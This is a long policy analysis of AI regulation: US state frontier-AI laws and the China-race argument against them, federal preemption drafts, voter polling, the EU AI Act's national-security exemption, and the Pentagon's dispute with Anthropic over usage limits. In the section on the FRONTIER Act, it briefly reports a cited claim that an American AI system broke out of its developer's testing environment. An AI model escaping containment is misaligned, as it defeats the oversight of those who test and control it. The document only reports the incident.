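California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover how they protect unreleased models from theft. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn of serious risks.

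The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

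The argument about small firms fails against the California and New York laws because start-ups with ten employees fall below the $500 million annual revenue threshold. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The remaining objection is the cost to a handful of very large companies.

Alexander tried to estimate the cost. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that already test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he supposed that a company could do the same work for $25 million. He put the cost of training OpenAI's next major model at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1% of training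 costs. Alexander added another 1% for the requests he expected next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

He also estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, an American developer can afford a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, that 2% loss shortens it by between three and six days.

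Several of these numbers are guesses, and Alexander got some of them from private conversations. If his estimate was ten times too low and the rules add 20%, the same calculation gives a loss of one to two months, which would matter if the lead is only several months. But to add 20%, the rules would have to require far more than publishing a plan and reporting accidents. SB 53 had been in force for more than three months when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how much sooner the model would have appeared without the law, but the law did not keep American developers from moving ahead.

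The laws may also make model theft harder, because critics can point out gaps in the security measures that companies have to describe. The audits in Illinois, which will not start until 2028, could matter more for security than California's disclosures because they check whether companies follow their published plans.

### A rival with rules of its own

China regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the internet regulator if they want to offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of ones it is not meant to answer. Since September 2025,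 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

China requires developers to register a model with the government before launching it to the public, which California does not. DeepSeek still released its reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its own. So a lack of rules does not explain China's speed, and an American developer that loses to a Chinese competitor can hardly blame a reporting duty when that competitor needed its government's approval.

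The Chinese rules do have a different purpose. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the tests cover political offences as well as ordinary harms. They do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model without being subject to them. Citizens cannot use them to find out what the state is doing with AI. They are poor evidence that the Chinese government takes the danger of uncontrollable or weaponised AI as seriously as the sponsors of SB 53 do.

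Part of the case for preemption still holds, because China's AI rules are national and a Chinese start-up does not have to compare the statutes of different provinces. Congress could give American start-ups the same convenience, with much better safeguards, by passing a federal AI law.

### Who uses the China argument

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

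The argument soon entered election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The fund said that state laws like his would open the door for China to win.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, the company endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to support regulation. It already published safety plans and test results, so a law requiring them would require little change from it while holding its competitors to the same standard. Its support therefore does little to show that the laws are right, but it is good evidence that at least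 one leading developer did not expect them to slow it down much.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such lobbying the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can gain security by giving up safety oversight. He accepts that AI poses real national security problems but argues that deregulation would solve them only if a lead in AI lasted, regulation slowed developers substantially, and the extra speed did more for security than the rules would have done. He thinks all three assumptions are false. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the others will, everyone becomes less safe, a situation he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

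Abiri's evidence on the first assumption is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in months or in military power, and Mythos Preview showed that a model can gain a dangerous ability that rivals lack. Rapid copying also creates a problem for his argument. If Chinese developers soon match whatever Americans build, American safety rules cannot keep dangerous abilities from others for long, although they can still reduce accidents and theft at home.

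To judge whether rules slow AI developers, Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is loose because factories covered by environmental rules are not trying to stay a few weeks ahead of a foreign military. Alexander's rough calculations are more directly about AI, and they suggest similarly small effects from the laws that states have actually passed.

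Abiri also argues that the belief survives because it is useful to companies that want less oversight and to politicians who want a simple story. He cites *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as part of a body of work that disputes the very idea of an AI race. A useful belief can still be true. One test of sincerity is whether the people who invoke China against safety rules also want to deny China the means to catch up. Alexander noticed that some of them, including David Sacks, opposed safety regulation while helping to loosen controls on chips. By his figures, large-scale chip sales could cut America's advantage over China in new computing power from about thirty to one to less than two to one, a far larger effect than that of a 2% rise in training costs.

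### From a freeze to a floor

According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, prominent officials began to take those risks more seriously.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and open their records to licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them.

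That division looks backwards if the goal is to compete with China. It would have overridden the laws on frontier developers, which cost those companies little, and spared the laws on use, which are more likely to slow adoption. It makes more sense as a way to divide authority between the federal government and the states, because one state's rule about training affects every other state, while its rule about hiring software mostly affects that state's residents.

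Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. Trade unions and consumer groups opposed the preemption clause. In a letter to Congress, so did 203 state legislators, of whom 104 were Democrats, 98 Republicans and one an independent (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). They feared that companies would use the clause in court to attack state laws it was supposed to leave alone. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest would do good.

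The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in its review of OpenAI's plan that preemption could also remove state rules years before the federal ones were ready.

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a company's size:

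- Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Companies with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records.

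The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No state has given itself a comparable power, so Congress would add a check on developers while limiting how officials could use it.

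Houchin supported this bill too, but her reasoning had changed. In July she pointed to an American AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and said that guardrails and innovation were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Within two months, she had used competition with China to argue both against state regulation and for federal regulation. The two positions are consistent if she only ever wanted a single standard. They also show that competition with China is of little help in deciding which rules a country should have.

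The July version still barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses this. Under its "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not published the full text.

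A federal floor would provide less uniformity than industry wanted, because companies would face a federal law and up to fifty sets of state additions. A good federal law would give most states less reason to add anything. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that requires fewer audits and gives the auditors more access is harder to rank.

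### What voters want

Several polls have asked Americans directly to choose between speed and safety. Gallup ran one in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the government's AI commission. The project is itself concerned about competition with China. Fox News asked registered voters a similar question in December 2025, as Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Change Research explicitly mentioned the American lead in its April 2026 survey, which Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The most recent poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September.

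| Survey | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster, 11% unsure |
| Fox News (Balara) | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
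| Change Research (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if that may give up the lead in AI to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The agreement crosses party lines. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep the rules. In the Change Research survey, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even after being told that it could mean losing the lead.

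The wording probably contributed to these results, since few people will tell a pollster that they oppose a "careful approach", and "slower" also sounds mild. None of the questions mentioned the dangers that security-first advocates fear, such as a Chinese cyberattack that American defences cannot stop. A question that mentioned such an attack might get a different answer, as might one that described an AI disaster at home in equal detail.

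Quinnipiac also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, though it was unclear how they ranked this against safety, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults the same month, most said that the country must develop AI faster than China but also that it should slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Perhaps they think the US lead is large enough to allow both, but more likely many have never had to choose between them.

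Americans show moderate enthusiasm for AI competition when pollsters don't mention safety. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% called it not too important or not important at all. More Republicans than Democrats considered it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

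In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House.

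The election result is weak evidence of public support for the RAISE Act. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices and noise. In the September survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 23% preferred the Democrats. The new majorities are far too small to override a veto, and the president had just accepted a voluntary safety accord with the industry in place of new federal rules. The public wants regulation, but Congress has not yet agreed on what it should be.

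Public opinion matters here whether or not the public understands AI, because the people who would suffer if a model helped someone build a weapon, or if a rival gained a dangerous advantage, are entitled to a say in which risk to take. Americans had already exercised that say by electing the state legislators who wrote these laws. The moratorium would have blocked the laws for a decade in the name of protecting free government, without offering a national law in their place.

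But majority preference cannot settle factual questions such as how many days a safety audit takes or how far behind Chinese developers are. The public seems to be mistaken about China's position. Pew found that 36% of Americans believed China was more advanced in AI, while only 12% believed the United States was. Anthropic and Alexander both put America ahead, though they disagree about how the race works. Voters in 1960 heard similarly bad information about Soviet missiles, and a frightened public can demand reckless speed as easily as caution.

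Voters can reasonably decide how much risk of falling behind to accept once they have a fair account of the facts, which supporters of preemption owe them. An administration with secret evidence that a particular rule endangers the country could show it to the responsible committees and ask them to change that rule. CCIA has estimated the cost of state laws in lost tax revenue, but a security case against SB 53 would require an estimate of how many weeks the law would take off the US lead in AI.

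## The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union settled the same conflict by dividing AI according to its purpose. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, lending and policing. It also regulates the companies that build general-purpose models. But the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Member states are mainly responsible for overseeing those systems, and their oversight varies considerably.

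### Where the line falls

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A private contractor working for an intelligence service is therefore as exempt as the service itself. The exemption also covers systems outside the EU if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained the exemption in recital 24 of the Act's preamble. They considered public international law a better framework for AI in war, including the use of lethal force. For national security, they cited the EU treaties, which make it the sole responsibility of each member state, and the particular needs of intelligence work.

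The exemption is hardest to apply to systems with several uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the example of software that recognises people at a distance, such as by matching faces on live street cameras against a watch list. Police may do this in public places only with authorisation, and only to find certain victims, prevent a specific threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. An intelligence service using the same cameras does not need authorisation under the Act.

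| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company offers the software to both police and intelligence services | Yes, the company must make it comply |
| Police scan a crowd for a murder suspect | Yes, with the limits on police use |
| An intelligence service or its contractor scans the same crowd to gather intelligence | No |
| Police borrow a system that a company made only for the intelligence service | Yes, police must check that it complies before using it |
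| A company supplies a system to the intelligence service alone | No |

Terrorism can be treated as a matter of either law enforcement or national security. It is one of the threats for which police may seek authorisation under the Act, and the EU Court of Justice has also given it as an example of a threat to national security. A government that fears a bomb at a march can have the police apply for permission to scan the crowd, or it can avoid the Act's procedure by giving the job to its intelligence service. Whether the intelligence service then needs permission depends mostly on national law.

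### How the governments got it

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, exempted only military systems. Member states' governments widened the exemption when they negotiated the law in the Council. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reconstructs the talks from more than 100 internal documents. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

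The European Parliament resisted the exemption, and one of its negotiators called the battle "one of the toughest and we lost it". After the final talks, held from 6 to 8 December 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reported that the recital on national security was the same as in the governments' negotiating position. It added that negotiators had adjusted the article to match recent EU laws on cybersecurity and data, so the exclusion was not unique to AI.

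The French statements that Maggiore and colleagues quote are about terrorism and business rather than a race with China. In an argument over a related ban, France wanted to keep the ability to search for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It also warned that companies might leave for places with weaker rights. France had an immediate use for such technology, since its constitutional court had approved AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. EUobserver reported that France, Italy and Greece were also among seven governments that sought a national security clause in a law protecting journalists, and that the clause would have let states use spyware on them.

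Maggiore and colleagues overstate what the governments won when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on protests. Under the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later, the Act covers police work even when it aims to prevent threats to public security. The guidelines are not binding, however, and a police force might argue that a particular operation concerned national security instead.

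### Who decides what counts as national security

Critics object that this argument is too easy to make. The EUobserver opinion article *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'* complained that the term has no strict, agreed definition and is therefore open to abuse. Critics have some reason to worry, because several European governments bought Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone, and journalists and opposition politicians were among its targets. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the affair set a bad precedent for using national security to get round EU oversight.

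The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country. It has refused to extend this to road safety or to the way a country organises its courts. But public security, which EU law does cover, has a similar definition. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can hardly apply that test in advance, when it puts a product on the market.

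The Court's most important rulings on the subject came on 6 October 2020. Britain, France and Belgium had laws requiring telecoms companies to keep or hand over the phone and internet records of everyone who used their networks. The governments argued that these laws protected national security and so lay outside EU law. The Court disagreed because the laws imposed duties on private companies, and only activities that a state carries out by itself were exempt.

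The Court then held that a state may order companies to keep everyone's data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Fighting crime, even serious crime, is not enough. The Court therefore accepted national security as a reason for a very intrusive measure, but required the government to show that the threat existed.

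France met that requirement easily. In April 2021 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified keeping everyone's data, provided the government reviewed the threat regularly. The government then ordered companies to keep the data for a year and renewed the order in the following years. If a threat persists, such renewals can make a temporary power permanent, even when a court insists on a time limit.

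Vogiatzoglou suggests that Article 2(3) contradicts the 2020 rulings because it exempts private companies as well as the state. Her argument is strongest for personal data, since the Court was interpreting privacy laws that still apply. If an intelligence service's AI relies on records that an internet provider collected, EU data protection law can apply even though the AI Act does not. Her argument is weaker for the duties the AI Act itself creates. Legislators could have left AI unregulated, so they can probably choose to regulate only part of it.

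Supporters of the exemption can also point to protections outside EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the law and ethics of AI in Brussels, replied that such protection usually starts after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain. Colaresi's retrospective oversight would allow for the delay, but only if someone eventually reviews the records, and people who never learn that a camera identified them have no reason to request a review.

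It is also unclear what the exemption adds to security. The Act could have protected secrecy without it, since it already lets police register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A government could fairly argue that its own judges and parliamentary committees are better placed to review secret work than an authority that enforces product rules, but the Act does not require a state to have such bodies before it uses the exemption. The exemption also removes the Act's requirements on accuracy and resistance to attack for systems that companies build only for intelligence services. This can make a country less safe, for example if a face-matching system misses a bomber and flags an innocent person.

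### The Council of Europe's version

The governments obtained a similar clause in the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024. Countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all.

The clause is looser than the EU's in one way, because it lacks the word "exclusively". But unlike Article 2(3), it requires that exempted activities still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. For members of the Council of Europe, that law includes the European Convention on Human Rights.

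Critics questioned why the treaty needed an exemption. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from non-governmental organisations that take part in the Council's work, called the human rights convention the centrepiece of the members' human rights system. That convention lets governments restrict some rights for national security if they justify each restriction, rather than excluding the whole subject. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* gives a more practical explanation, that such exemptions are usually needed to satisfy many nations. The United States, Israel and Japan had joined the negotiations.

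The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The Commission had proposed carrying it out only through the AI Act and other existing EU law, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*. On that basis, ratification gives European intelligence services no new duties.

### Models that serve everyone

An exemption based on purpose is hardest to apply to frontier AI, since one model can draft a hospital's letters and sort an army's intelligence reports. Whether the exemption covers such a model depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is the finished product built around a model. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", while the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus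 on AI* (2026) shows. The drafters evidently knew how to exempt models but did not do so for national security.

A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps its duties even if an army is among its customers. It must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, it generally must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A European defence ministry that buys a commercial model, as the Pentagon has done, gets a model that has been through these checks. But the Act does not require anyone to check the targeting or surveillance system that the ministry builds with it.

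The Act is less clear about a model that a company trains solely for an army. The wording does not exempt such a model, but Article 2(3) also protects national powers over security in general, and the rules on models apply only once a developer puts one on the market. A government with enough money could probably have a frontier model built that the Act would not cover.

Vogiatzoglou expects companies to find little profit in products that only intelligence services can buy, and suspects that the exemption may turn out to be more of a "power play" than a tool. She also thinks that companies supplying both police and intelligence services will need two versions of each product. That seems unnecessary, because under the Act's recital on the exemption, an intelligence service may use a compliant product for purposes the Act does not cover. This places little burden on security work, but also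 means that a product's compliance does little to limit what an intelligence service does with it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the developer clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

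### The delays of July 2026

Those high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to postpone them, but did not change Article 2(3). The duties for uses such as hiring, lending and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

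According to the preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the dates were moved because the technical standards companies needed were late, member states had been slow to set up their regulators, and keeping the old dates would have raised costs too much. Security was not the stated reason. Competitiveness appears as a wider aim of the law, particularly in the relief for medium-sized companies. A preamble records only the reasons that legislators agreed to put in writing, but these are plausible, since companies would struggle to prove that they meet an unfinished standard.

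The delay postponed rules on using AI but left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones. This is close to the policy that follows from the China argument, since rules on use are more likely to slow adoption, but European legislators chose it for administrative reasons.

Police also gained time, because the Commission's draft guidelines set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use. The bans, including the limits on live face recognition, have applied since February 2025. A year later, police had more rules to follow than intelligence services did, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, regulators had not announced any enforcement action.

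## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and until 2026 the supplier's contract set some of the limits on how its armed forces used a commercial AI model. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for most military work but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

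### The contract and the demand

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin drew on emails and sworn statements from both sides. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year contract.

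Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its public one, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The two remaining bans were written into a contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

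In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy.

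On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the military needed a product that the first would label a security risk.

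Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a boycott and that no intimidation would change its position.

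OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide

The government argues that if the law allows a military use of AI, the people who answer to voters should decide whether to adopt it. Voters elect the president, who directs the armed forces under laws that Congress writes. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use replaces those officials' judgement with its own. Hegseth wrote that the choice belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

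The government also argues that commanders must be able to rely on their tools, because a unit that plans an operation around Claude cannot stop halfway to ask whether the supplier approves. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026) makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when the supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

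Calling a company during an operation would be a bad way to run a war, because the executive who answered would know little about the situation and bear no responsibility for the soldiers involved. In early March, Amodei wrote that private companies should not take part in operational decisions, and that the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas" (Anthropic). That is hard to reconcile with the call Michael described, because granting an exception during an operation is an operational decision. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role beyond its usage policy. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the ban, that he had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about.

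Anthropic argues that surveillance law is out of date. Amodei told Michael that AI allows surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, federal agencies can buy phone location records without a judge's approval. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data, some of it about Americans, and did not think it needed a warrant. When human analysts had to read the records, most people's went unread. A model could combine them into a profile of each person in a city, and a clause permitting "all lawful uses" might well allow this.

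On autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare without human control. Anthropic knows a good deal about how its own model fails, and Amodei said the proposed limits came from that knowledge rather than from second-guessing military expertise. This argument supports a warning better than it supports a ban, because the Pentagon tests each model before using it and may judge a risk acceptable in war. The argument will also no longer apply once models become reliable enough, whereas the objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as they improve.

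Both sides said they were defending democracy. The government meant the authority of elected officials, while Amodei meant the freedoms that AI could "undermine, rather than defend". The government's claim to speak for voters is weaker than Hegseth made it sound, because Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon use AI to analyse the data it buys about everyone. Congress has only not forbidden it, and in secret programmes the executive's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows. Anthropic has no mandate from voters. Its limit on surveillance also protected only Americans, and its policy let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyse intelligence on foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

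A supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms has more power when the Pentagon has fewer alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal did not block the Pentagon from doing anything, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But the refusal would not protect Americans from surveillance either, since the Pentagon could use a competitor's model. If Claude were the only model good enough, the refusal would restrain the armed forces, and a private company would hold a power over them that voters had not granted. A supplier's limits are therefore a poor long-term substitute for law, and are more useful as a warning. Voters and legislators learned from this dispute that the Pentagon would not accept a contract ruling out the two uses, which they might not have found out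 if Anthropic had quietly signed.

### Two laws, opposite results

Hegseth relied on two similar-sounding statutes. The first, passed in 2010, is section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The second, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it went to a different court. Anthropic sued under both on 9 March.

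| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
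| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The contract dispute, not the criticism, led to the exclusion |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Lin had blocked the measures in March while the case continued. Michael objected that her ruling contained "dozens of factual errors" and came during a conflict, Fox News reported. In August she found that the government's reasons rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The government then no longer pressed its claim that Anthropic had a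 backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic itself.

The department had also skipped steps meant to keep such a power in check. The law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain the decision to congressional committees. Neither Michael in his memorandum nor Hegseth in his letters to the committees said which alternatives the department had considered, and the department conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. Lin found no legal basis for the wider boycott by contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

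The D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The armed forces were then fighting Iran and confirmed that they were using advanced AI tools in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News.

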